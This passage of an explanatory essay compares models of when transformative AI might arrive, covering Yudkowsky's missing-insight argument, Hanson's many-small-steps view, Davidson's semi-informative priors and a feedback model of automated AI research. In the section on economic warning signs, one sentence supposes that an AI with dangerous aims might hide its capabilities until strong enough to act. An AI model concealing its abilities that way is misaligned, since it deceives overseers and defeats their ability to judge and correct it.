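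The odds change even more if several insights are missing and researchers must find them in order. Suppose that each takes 20 years on average:

| Missing insights | Mean wait | Next year | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
| 2 | 40 years | 0.12% | 2.6% | 26% |
| 3 | 60 years | 0.002% | 0.2% | 8% |

Part of the drop comes from the longer average wait. But even if three equal insights take an average of 20 years in total, the chance of arrival within five years is 4%, compared with 22% for a single insight with the same average wait.

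So someone can believe that AGI needs a new paradigm and still expect it to arrive late. One person who replied to the 2017 essay thought AI was probably further away than Yudkowsky did, and expected it to need new theoretical breakthroughs as well as larger versions of existing methods. They would not guess how long the breakthroughs would take, but were confident that strong AI would not arrive in five to ten years using only published ideas.

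In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how many insights are missing, and that nobody will know after the next breakthrough either. Taken literally, this also gives a constant hazard rate. Suppose that insights come at random times, one every four years on average, and that each has a one-in-five chance of being the last one needed, however many came before. AGI then takes five insights and 20 years on average, but the chance that it comes within the next year stays at about 5% until it arrives. If researchers knew that exactly five insights were missing, the chance for next year would be about 7 in a million.

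So not knowing how many insights remain can affect a forecast as much as one giant step would. But the one-in-five figure is a guess, and a forecaster should lower it each time a breakthrough turns out not to be the last.

### Language models and the missing insight

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said that GPT-3, an early large language model, and MuZero, a game-playing program, had "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". They handled a wide range of tasks by memorising shallow patterns from large amounts of data, but neither was as deeply general as a chimp. Yudkowsky accepted that evolution had produced nothing quite like this. He still saw no clear reason to expect a stage at which AI has most of the depth of human intelligence and covers most of the same domains, but has only a fraction of the impact.

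Later language models are evidence against the strongest form of the missing-gear argument, in which a system that lacks one component can do little. They converse, write software and help to produce research papers, whether or not they lack something that general intelligence needs. These abilities are consistent with a weaker form, in which some component is still missing and the models will improve sharply when someone adds it. Because the models are already useful, a smaller jump would be enough to reach general intelligence.

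In 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that some leading researchers would not believe AGI was imminent until an AI seemed smart in conversation, which he equated with the AI already being AGI. A reader later asked whether ChatGPT was therefore AGI. ChatGPT did seem smart to many people, but they kept disagreeing about how far away AGI was. This is some evidence against equating seeming smart in conversation with being AGI, but it fits the prediction that no sign would settle how close AGI was.

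A jump could also come from model size alone. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as GPT-2. Astral Codex Ten describes the possibility that developers make such an increase every few years, and that most of the resulting models are ordinary but one changes the world. If a much larger model appears every four years, and each has a one-in-five chance of crossing the threshold, the mean wait is again about 20 years. But the chance is about 20% in a year when such a model is due and close to zero in the years between. Anyone who follows the construction of data centres could have a fair idea of when the next one is due.

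## The view that many small steps give a long and visible approach

Hanson accepts that a single breakthrough could produce human-level AI with little warning, but he thinks Yudkowsky and others overestimate the chance. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that, by default, he expects AI to progress mostly through small advances, as computer science and other technologies have. His evidence includes how often researchers cite each paper and how steadily the best locomotives improved. If AI follows the same pattern, the arrival date should be close to its mean, so an early surprise is unlikely.

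Hanson doesn't think one dramatic result should change this view. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, seemed to him to be a lump, but one in keeping with the previous seventy years of computing. When Yudkowsky cited its successor, AlphaGo Zero, as evidence of lumpiness, Hanson answered in 2018 that one big advance, like one big earthquake, should barely change anyone's estimate of how often big ones occur. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

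### Why big ideas may not cause big jumps

Fundamental insights usually need many small, matching insights before anyone can use them. Hanson thinks this smooths the overall pace even where the ideas themselves are lumpy. Suppose the mean wait is still 200 years, but AI needs one big insight, which takes 100 years on average, followed by 100 small improvements that average a year each. Arrival within 50 years is then practically impossible, because the small improvements alone take about a century. But the date is still hard to predict, with a relative spread of 0.5, the same as for four equal steps. Nearly all of that spread comes from the wait for the insight.

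So the small improvements rule out an early surprise without fixing the date. They also give plenty of warning if they come after the insight, because researchers who have the insight can expect AI in about a century, give or take ten years. In Yudkowsky's picture of a machine with one gear missing, the insight comes last. This order doesn't change the odds of each date as seen from the start, but once the small improvements are complete, AI has a 1% chance of arriving each year and nobody can see it coming.

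Hanson makes a separate argument about breadth in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He accepts that change is often lumpy within a narrow technology, but says these jumps add up to smoother change across a wide one, such as energy or transport. "Mental tasks" is a wider category still, so an advance that transformed all of it would have to be extraordinarily large. For example, if overall ability is the average over 100 equally important kinds of task, doubling performance at one raises the average by 1%.

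This averaging works well only if the jumps are independent. Suppose that progress on each of the 100 kinds of task has a relative spread of 1 over some period. If the jumps are independent, the average has a relative spread of 0.10. If a fifth of the variance in each comes from advances that they all share, the spread is 0.46, and adding more kinds of task can't bring it below about 0.45. AI does have shared advances, such as the transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that improved systems for both text and images within a few years. Breadth is therefore a good reason to expect smooth progress only if most advances help with just a few tasks.

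### Lumpy tools and lumpy tasks

Hanson expects most advances to be specific because he thinks intelligence is a large kit of tools. He told AI Impacts that in industry, education and business, most of the value lies in the many specific tools and relatively little in the most general ones. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will be small because most tools supply only a small share of total ability. For example, a 50% improvement to a tool that supplies a thousandth of total ability raises the total by only 0.05%.

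Hanson considered the objection that researchers have found only small pieces so far because they have not yet reached the big ones. Intelligence would then have to be fundamentally simple, which is possible if it has ten big pieces but not if it has 100,000. Hanson suspects that people expect simplicity because they picture intelligence as what the best academics have, and academics prize a few elegant ideas. He says that firms and living things compete through many small things.

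Hanson also compared the brain to a computer program with 100,000 lines of code that spends 90% of its time running 100 of them. Because the brain runs its parts in parallel, those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume. A researcher who understood them would understand 90% of the brain by volume but still have 99.9% of the code to work out. That remaining code handles situations that rarely arise but matter when they do. For the same reason, Hanson would want to see an artificial bee survive in a hive, among predators and parasites, and would not be impressed if it only performed the bee's dance.

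Building a mind with many tools may still take only a few research advances, if one learning method can find most of the tools by itself. Hanson saw that someone who thinks existing machine learning could do nearly everything, given enough data and computing power, will expect far less work ahead than someone who thinks the methods are wrong. In 2019, he pointed to many problems that the methods of the time could not solve. Language models have since weakened his case, because one general training procedure now produces systems that translate, write software and hold conversations.

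As an AI researcher, Hanson had noticed that researchers credited a system's architecture in their papers, when most good systems seemed to be good because people had put a lot of work into them. He proposed an experiment that could change his mind, in which researchers would vary the architecture and the amount of work separately and measure how much each matters. A 10% improvement in performance from a better architecture would make little difference to when AI arrives, but a hundredfold improvement could let one team suddenly leap ahead of everyone else.

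Tasks can also be lumpy, meaning that one system does a wide range of them. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson's 2019 post on a report by Eric Drexler, distinguishes this from lumpy innovation. Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, such as interpreting requests, suggesting designs and testing software. Learning a task would be a separate service from doing it. The collection could be as capable as a general agent, and could improve itself, without any one system rewriting its own code.

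Drexler's critics think that broad systems would be more efficient. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that in deep learning, a system that learns a whole task from end to end usually beats one assembled from parts. He agreed that services would probably come first, because they need less computing power, but expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. Another critic pointed out that merging services would be efficient if many of them need similar faculties. Hanson replied that the best machine learning systems already have a lot of internal structure and that broader ones will need more. He compared the critics to Marx and Engels, who wrongly expected a single monopolist to dominate each industry.

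Today's language models look more like what the critics expected, since one model does many jobs. But this doesn't settle how lumpy innovation is. A general model can improve through hundreds of small changes, and a thousand separate services can all improve suddenly when someone finds a better training method. Drexler's argument bears more on how much warning people get than on when transformative AI arrives. If services reach human level one by one, people can see how many tasks remain.

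### What being halfway implies

The ten-step model supports Hanson's claim that a field which took decades to get halfway is very unlikely to finish in the next five years. But the argument holds only if the second half consists of several steps. Suppose instead that the first half took a century and the second half is a single breakthrough that takes another century on average. The chance of arrival within five years is then 4.9%, about twice the chance from a constant annual probability of one in 200.

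The argument also requires rough knowledge of the distance, as Hanson granted. To see how rough that knowledge can be, suppose the steps are so small that luck plays no part, and the only uncertainty is how much work remains. In the table below, a typical error of a factor of two means the true wait is between half and twice the estimate about two-thirds of the time, and is equally likely to be longer or shorter than the estimate.

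| Typical error in the estimate | Chance within 5 years, if the estimate is 100 years | Chance within 5 years, if the estimate is 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.001% | 16% |
| Factor of 3 | 0.3% | 26% |
| Factor of 5 | 3% | 33% |
| Factor of 10 | 10% | 38% |
| Constant rate, for comparison | 2.5% (one in 200 a year) | 22% (one in 20 a year) |

When transformative AI is a century away, an estimate accurate to within a factor of three is enough to support Hanson's conclusion, but a factor of five is too rough. When it is ten years away, even a factor of three is too rough.

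Hanson's argument is also weaker when the expected wait is shorter, even if researchers know exactly how many steps remain. If ten equal steps take 20 years on average and five are complete after a decade, the chance of finishing next year is about 0.02%, compared with 4.9% at a constant rate. But the chance of finishing within five years is 11%, which is half the constant-rate figure of 22%. Someone who expects AI in about ten years can therefore use the argument to dismiss the chance that it arrives next year, but not the chance that it arrives within five years.

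A field that is halfway through the work may also be much more than halfway through the time. If research effort has long been doubling every 24 years, the second half of the work takes about 24 years, even if the first half took a century. With a doubling time of five years, the second half takes about five years. Hanson said his projection holds only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar. His inference from past decades is sound for a field whose workforce and budget grow slowly, but much weaker for one that is expanding fast.

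### Small steps do not always fix the date

Hanson's evidence concerns how much each advance is worth, but the date depends on how long each one takes. In the example with one insight and 100 small improvements, the insight would account for half the expected wait and nearly all the uncertainty even if it were worth no more than any single improvement. Hanson's evidence that most value comes from small advances therefore supports a predictable date only if those advances also take up most of the time. Rare large steps can also double the spread of dates while supplying less than a fifth of the progress.

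Hanson's own work on population raises another difficulty. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he argues that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. He expects falling fertility to shrink the population, and with it the economy, starting in about thirty years. Innovation would then stop, perhaps for centuries, unless human-level AI arrived first to replace the missing workers.

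To estimate how much innovation can still take place, Hanson supposes that the economy doubles every D years until the peak and then halves every H years. Over the whole of the decline, it produces as much as a growing economy would in

D × log₂(1 + H/D) years.

With D at 24 and H at 60, that is about 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives about 73 years' worth of innovation at the old, growing pace. Other assumptions about fertility give 58 to 92 years. Hanson thinks reaching human-level AI within that limit will be "quite a challenge."

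Small steps make the amount of innovation AI needs predictable, but the arrival date also depends on the pace of innovation. Suppose the amount is known and the steps are so small that luck plays no part. Under Hanson's middle assumptions, 60 years' worth of innovation would take about 100 calendar years, and 70 years' worth would take about 208. If AI needs 75 years' worth, it doesn't arrive until fertility recovers and growth resumes, plausibly many centuries later. A forecaster could therefore know the amount to within 10% or so and still be wrong about the date by centuries.

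### Progress can be gradual, fast and soon

Paul Christiano also expects fairly continuous progress, but his argument doesn't depend on a long wait. He reasons that if someone can build an impressive technology now, someone could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would still have been useful. According to Astral Codex Ten, he predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years. He puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

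Hanson's forecast describes the order of events but not when they begin. If output doubled in eight years, then in four, then two, then one, his prediction would hold and the whole sequence would take only 15 years. It could start next year or in a century. So someone can agree with Hanson that the steps are small and still expect transformative AI soon, because they think few steps remain or that researchers are taking them quickly.

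Hanson expects a slow approach and then very rapid change. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he predicts that once human-level AI is as cheap to rent as human workers, the world will change more in five years than in the previous three hundred. Factories could then make everything needed to build and run more factories, including the workers, and the economy could double every few months. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk about AI and jobs, argues that adapting the structure of work to AI takes decades, and that this has hardly begun even in software engineering, which adopted coding agents early. If so, change would be slower, and transformative AI, which Karnofsky defined by its effect on society, could arrive well after AGI.

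Yudkowsky doubts that a gradual approach would be visible. Progress may look smooth only to someone who finds the right measure afterwards. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. A minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark in the year the IQ goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

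Economic output could be an especially poor warning sign. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the technology works, so the gains never show up in output. An AI with dangerous aims might also pretend to be less capable until it was strong enough to act. Both could happen even if the underlying steps are small, so someone who relies on Christiano's four-year doubling as a signal to prepare might never see it.

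### Hanson's later statements

Hanson has kept to a distant date for human-level AI. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were the well-known examples of AI, his median for that date was 2150. His uncertainty was wide, but he was "pretty sure" human-level AI would not come within thirty years.

Those two statements are consistent even if there are far fewer than 100 steps. With a median about 125 years away, the chance of arrival within thirty years is 15% for a single memoryless step, 6% for two equal steps and 3% for three. Uncertainty about the distance is a stronger reason to doubt his confidence. If luck plays no part but his estimate has a typical error of a factor of three, the chance is about 10%. In the same piece, Hanson says people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". He means that they mistake impressive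 demonstrations for signs that AI is close, but bad judgement could also lead someone to put AI too far away.

In *AI is Acceleration*, a post from early 2026, Hanson wrote that recent events had taught people little more about the social impact of future AI. The post gives no new date and does not return to lumpiness, but it advises people to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs to AI. His earlier *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* describes how such insurance might work. One possible trigger is a fall in the share of people in the labour force from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years. A seller would split a broad bundle of shares, bonds and property into two claims, one that pays if this happens by a set date and one that pays if it does not. Workers would buy the first claim. Jobs could collapse this fast even if AI approaches human level gradually, provided machines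 become cheaper than people in many occupations at about the same time.

Experts could all see the steps in AI progress, but they disagreed about how many were left. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as having "gradually but relentlessly been getting a bit more useful every month" for years. Expert forecasts did not change gradually. Short timelines became popular after new reasoning models came out in late 2024, scepticism followed during 2025, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

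## The view that the difficulty is unknown, so the chance per year must be estimated

A forecaster who cannot tell how many steps remain still knows that researchers have been trying to build AGI since the 1950s without success. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to estimate the odds of AGI from that fact. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth launched AI as a field. Since then, this person has heard only how much research and computing power went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI, so they know nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be built in the years ahead.

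### Laplace's rule of succession

The method starts from a puzzle set by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, and wants the chance that it rises tomorrow. Estimating this from the share of past days with a sunrise gives 100%, which is far too confident after three days. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day and that, before the first day, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the share of sunrises.

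For AGI, each year is a trial, and the years from 1956 to 2020 count as 64 failures. The chance of success in the next year is then 1/66. The chance of failure in all of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

Davidson thinks this is much too high. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody should have believed that in 1956, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed at once. The rule's answer also depends on the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

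### The generalised rule

Davidson keeps the idea of a fixed but unknown chance per trial and lets the forecaster choose a more sensible starting point. If the first trial has a chance of 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v).

Here v is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how strongly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

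Davidson's central choice is a first-trial probability of 1/300, with one virtual success and a start in 1956. After 64 years without AGI, the chance that it arrives in 2021 is 1/364. The chance that it does not arrive in any of the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, or 363/379. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 4.2%.

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson had only rough comparisons for choosing it. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields reached took a median of 75 years. That list leaves out failures, so Davidson cautiously inferred a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of one in 300. Unsolved mathematical conjectures have about a one in 170 chance of being resolved each year, though proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. Davidson also argued that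 the figure should be below one in 100, because if every technology that scientists are working on had better odds than that, we should expect an implausible number of transformative inventions. He settled on a range from one in 1,000 to one in 100 and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose the first-trial probability is one in 100 and a century of research fails. The estimate falls to one in 1,100 with 0.1 virtual successes, one in 200 with one, and one in 110 with ten. Davidson finds the drop to one in 1,100 too large and the drop to one in 110 too small, and prefers a value between 0.5 and 1. Using 0.5 in the central case lowers the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

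The start date determines how many failures count. Davidson considered 2000 as an alternative to 1956 because computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable around 2000.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, counting from 1956 | AGI by 2036, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 12% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

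The start date makes little difference in the lower rows because someone who always expected AGI to be hard learns little from its absence. A starting estimate of one in 300 falls only to one in 364 after the 64 failures. Davidson concludes that "people have tried for decades and failed" is a poor argument for a very low forecast. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% must have thought it extremely hard from the start or be using other evidence, such as a judgement of how far away it is.

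### Why the estimated chance falls

In this model the true chance per year never changes, but the forecaster's estimate of it falls with each year that passes without AGI. Suppose AGI is either fairly easy, with a 5% chance each year, or very hard, with a 0.2% chance, and both seem equally likely at first. The estimate for the first year is the average, 2.6%. If AGI were easy, the chance of 64 years without it would be less than 4%. After those 64 years, the forecaster should put the chance that AGI is easy at only about 4%, and the estimate for the next year drops to 0.4%.

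In the Erlang model, which assumes a known number of steps with known average waits, the chance per year rises over time instead. The table compares the two patterns. It uses Hanson's one in 200 for the single step, ten steps averaging 20 years each for the Erlang model, and one virtual success for the unknown rate.

| Years without AGI | One step, known rate | One step, unknown rate | Ten steps, known average waits |
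|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% a year | 0.5% a year | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.33% | 0.19% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 1.4% |

Not knowing the rate also makes very long waits more likely. The chance of waiting more than 400 years is 33% with the unknown rate and 14% with the known one. The mean wait is infinite whenever the forecaster uses one virtual success or fewer, because very small yearly chances remain possible. The median is still 199 years. So a forecaster with this view can't start from Hanson's "mean of 200 years" and has to compare medians or first-year chances.

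The estimate falls faster when it starts higher. Someone who starts with a one in 20 chance per year gives AGI a 21% chance of arriving within five years. After ten years without AGI, they would give it a 15% chance of arriving in the next five.

### Several goals instead of one

Modelling AGI as a single repeated trial makes it as likely in 1957 as in any later year, which is wrong if AGI needs several separate achievements, such as planning, memory and efficient learning. Davidson therefore built a version in which AGI arrives only once researchers have reached all of several goals. Each goal has its own unknown difficulty and its own falling estimate of the chance of success per year. Researchers work on all the goals in parallel, and progress on one is not evidence about the others.

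Adding goals would make AGI less likely if each goal were no easier than AGI was in the single-goal model. Davidson had already allowed for this when he chose a first-trial probability as low as one in 300. To isolate the effect of having several goals, he kept the chance of AGI within the first century at about 25% by making each goal easier as the number of goals rose. The first-decade figures below come from the same formula.

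| Goals | First-trial probability of each | AGI in the first 10 years | AGI by 2036, if none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 100 | about 2 in 5 | 2 in a million | 6.9% |

Requiring many goals makes early success almost impossible but slightly raises the chance of AGI by 2036. The forecaster in isolation knows only that at least one goal is unmet in 2020. With two goals, there is a 56% chance that only one is left, in which case AGI has an 8.9% chance of arriving by 2036, and a 44% chance that both are left, in which case it has only a 0.8% chance. The weighted average is 5.4%. With 100 goals, each must be fairly easy for AGI to have a 25% chance within a century, so an average of only two or three would remain by 2020.

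Davidson also simulated a version in which researchers must reach several goals in order. With ten goals, the yearly chance of success stays low for longer than with a single goal. It becomes the higher of the two after about 50 years, and from then on they stay within about a factor of two of each other.

This weakens Hanson's argument from many steps. By 2020 researchers had been working on AI for 64 years, so knowing the original number of steps is no longer enough to know how many remain.

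The odds change enormously when the forecaster knows how many goals are still unmet. In an appendix, Davidson gives each goal an optimistic first-trial probability of one half and supposes that a known number are unmet after 64 years.

| Goals known to remain | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Three remaining goals are enough to bring the chance by 2036 below 1%. But these figures depend heavily on the goals being independent. They would be the same if researchers had started with 1,000 goals and already reached 997, even though most people would then expect them to reach the last three quickly too. If one new method could achieve all three, they should count as one goal.

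The results also depend on Davidson's decision to hold the chance of completion within the first century at 25%. With that same chance, ten memoryless steps with known average waits give about 7% by 2036, almost the same as his 100 goals. The mean time to complete all ten, counted from 1956, is then about 129 years. If the mean is 200 years, as in Hanson's example, the chance by 2036 is 0.6%. So two people who both expect ten steps, and don't know how many are done, can make forecasts that differ by a factor of ten because they disagree about how long such projects usually take.

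Davidson also considered the more pessimistic assumption that AGI needs so many hard, independent achievements that a century of work had almost no chance of producing it. Under this assumption, the forecast for 2036 can be very low. He thought this possible but saw no good reason to be confident of it, because scientific fields have often reached ambitious goals within a century.

### Trials counted in research and computing power

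A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's alternative is to count each 1% increase in the cumulative researcher-years spent on AI as one trial.

This unit comes from a standard economic model of research. If A is the level of AI technology and L is the number of researchers, A grows at a rate of δ × L × A^φ. The constant δ measures how productive researchers are, and φ describes how earlier progress helps or hinders later work. As long as φ is below 1, which Davidson infers from the history of research in the 20th century, A is proportional to a fixed power of the total researcher-years. Each 1% increase in total research then raises A by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% if φ is 0.5. Davidson assumes that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

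He counts percentage increases in research because nobody knows even roughly how much AGI needs. According to a note in the version on Open Philanthropy's site, counting each researcher-year equally would put nearly all the probability within one or two orders of magnitude of research effort. With research growing exponentially, most of the probability would then fall in a single period of about 20 years.

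When total research grows at a steady percentage rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year. Davidson based his one-in-300 chance on a year of 4.3% growth, the average for US research from 1930 to 2014. He estimated that AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so each year counts as about two and a half trials. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 failed trials, and the 16 years to 2036 add about 40 more trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, about double the calendar-year figure.

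The chance for 2021 alone also doubles, from about 0.27% to 0.54%, although no single advance is larger. If total research then grew twice as fast, next year's chance would double again. If the number of researchers stopped growing, each further 1% increase in total research would take longer and the yearly chance would fall. A forecaster can therefore use budgets and hiring to predict whether the yearly chance will rise or fall, without predicting any breakthrough.

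Davidson did the same with computing power, counting each 1% increase in the largest amount used to train an AI system as a trial. With the central first-trial probability, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if the largest training run that year costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Both figures depend on Davidson's assumption that doubling total research is worth five doublings of computing power, a ratio based loosely on progress in image recognition.

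Counting failed attempts from a later date raises these figures. AGI may have been impossible until a training run used as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. GPT-3 used about 300 times Davidson's estimate of that amount, so by 2020 only a few attempts had failed. On this view, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 13% with low spending and 22% with high spending. Davidson averaged several such methods and arrived at 15%.

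One of those methods assumes that the search probably has an end. Someone who knows their keys are in one of ten drawers has a one in ten chance of finding them in the first, a one in nine chance in the second if the first is empty, and certainty by the last, so each failure raises the chance for the next attempt. Davidson applied this reasoning to AGI by assuming it will probably arrive before a training run uses as much computation as all the nervous systems in human evolutionary history. Spreading most of the probability evenly across the tenfold increases in computation up to that point gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if spending is low and 29% if it is high. Whether past failures should lower or raise the yearly chance therefore depends on whether the forecaster can set an upper limit on the difficulty.

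### Objections to treating research as repeated trials

Research is cumulative, so years of work on AI aren't independent trials with the same chance of success. Davidson accepts this and gives three replies. A forecaster can start counting trials later, once early success has become possible, or use the version of the model with several goals. Davidson also argues in an appendix that a forecaster can ignore the trials and judge the forecast by its probability distribution over the total effort AGI might need.

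Davidson expects any other reasonable curve based on the same assumptions about how hard AGI is, how much to learn from failure and how fast inputs will grow to give a chance of AGI by 2036 within a factor of two of the central rule's. The central rule gives 4.2%, a known constant chance of one in 300 a year gives 5.2%, and a flat curve on which every year is equally likely gives 5.3%. Davidson admits that the argument is not conclusive, since he tested only a few alternatives.

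Davidson also allows an exception for a curve that gives 2020 to 2036 an unusually high or low probability. He considers such a curve unreasonable for someone isolated since 1956, but people who follow AI often believe in one. Hanson gives the period an unusually low probability because he thinks researchers can see that many steps remain, while someone who thinks existing methods are close to AGI gives it an unusually high one. Davidson's appendix gives neither a reason to change their mind, because it leaves out the evidence they rely on.

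Hanson, one of the report's academic reviewers, writes in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions and conclusions clear in the abstract and introduction, so a reader who trusts the authors can skip the rest. In other papers, he writes, the key assumptions are scattered and readers have to dig for them. Davidson lists the four inputs in his published summary and warns there that the first-trial probability is important and very uncertain. But his detailed reasons for setting it at one in 300 are in separate supplements, so a reader who skips them is taking the most important number on trust.

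### The 8% estimate and what came after it

Davidson gave 30% weight to each of three ways of counting trials (by years, by research and by computing power) and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had made AGI likely by 2020, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, puts the combined forecast at about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

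Those odds date from 2021. In the simplest version of the model, the six years since 2020 count only as six more failures, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. Many forecasters raised their estimates over the same years because AI systems became much more capable, which is evidence the person in isolation doesn't have.

Davidson had named this as a weakness, though in 2021 he thought it made the near-term odds too high. AI systems were then so far from AGI that a forecaster might rule it out for the next five years, and doing so cut the 8% to 4.6%. He also noted that expert surveys and a colleague's estimate of the computing power AGI would need both gave earlier dates than his report.

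Davidson's later work pointed to earlier dates too. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that the colleague's report had a median of about 30 years, that Davidson's 2021 report implied a much longer wait, and that his later report on "compute-centric takeoff" implied a much shorter one. The model in that later report estimates how much computing power AGI needs and how soon developers will have it. In its main scenario, AI can do all human cognitive work by about 2040.

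## How step size spreads the date when AI speeds up its own research

Davidson's later model includes a feedback loop, in which AI that helps with research brings better AI sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson gave each of more than sixty parameters a range of possible values, then ran many simulations, each using one value drawn from every range. This method accounts for uncertainty about the strength of the feedback, but not for randomness in when discoveries arrive. In October 2026, Li and colleagues modeled that randomness by taking a smooth model of AI research that speeds itself up and breaking its progress into steps that arrive at random times. They then calculated how the size of the steps affects the date of the speedup.

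### The feedback loop

The smooth model comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* It starts at the point where AI does all the work of AI research. Better AI then amounts to a larger research workforce, and a larger workforce builds better AI. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective number of researchers, A grows at a rate of

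dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The two exponents pull in opposite directions:

- λ measures how much extra researchers help. At the central estimate of 1.40, doubling the workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At the central estimate of 1.01, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth rate that a workforce of fixed size can achieve.

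The model assumes that, under full automation, doubling software quality also doubles the workforce. Together, the two effects make progress about 1.31 times as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks.

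Acceleration requires the ratio r = λ/β to be above 1, and the central estimates put it at about 1.39. An endless series of doublings would then take 19 months in total, at which point software quality would be infinite. Chan and colleagues treat this "blow-up" as a sign that the equation has stopped applying, since physical limits must eventually bring r below 1. But software would reach a high threshold of quality only shortly before the blow-up, so the date of the blow-up is a useful stand-in for the date of very advanced AI.

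The estimate of λ is surprisingly high. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes λ as at most 1 in the growth theory behind this equation, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, the doublings take about 26 months in total instead of 19.

### Steps that arrive at random

In Li and colleagues' version, software quality stays level until a step arrives and multiplies it by a fixed factor. The waits between steps are memoryless and get shorter on average as quality rises. If each step doubles quality, the average waits are 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, and so on. In this model, blow-up is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, whatever the step size, so chance affects only when it happens.

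| Gain from each step | Mean time to blow-up | Relative spread | Effective number of steps | Middle 90% of dates | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 0.04 | 515 | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 0.14 | 54 | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (doubling) | 19.0 months | 0.37 | 7.4 | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 0.65 | 2.4 | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

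Li and colleagues call these numbers illustrations of the model and not forecasts. Nobody has measured how large a typical step in AI research is.

Blow-up takes infinitely many steps, but the first few can account for most of the uncertainty in its date, because they take most of the time and later steps come too quickly to add much. If each average wait is q times the one before, the relative spread in the time to blow-up is √((1−q)/(1+q)). For doublings, q is 0.76 and the spread is 0.37. The first three doublings account for 80% of the variance in the date. With tenfold steps, the first step alone accounts for 83%.

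### What the comparison holds fixed

The last column of the table depends on a choice. Li and colleagues gave every version the same initial speed on a logarithmic scale, which makes the mean date later when steps are large, as in the case without feedback. Other choices give very different chances of blow-up within a year:

| Held the same for both step sizes | Doubling steps | Tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|
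| Initial speed on a logarithmic scale | 14% | 20% |
| Mean date, at 19 months | 14% | 33% |
| Average amount of quality added per month at the start | 14% | 1.2% |

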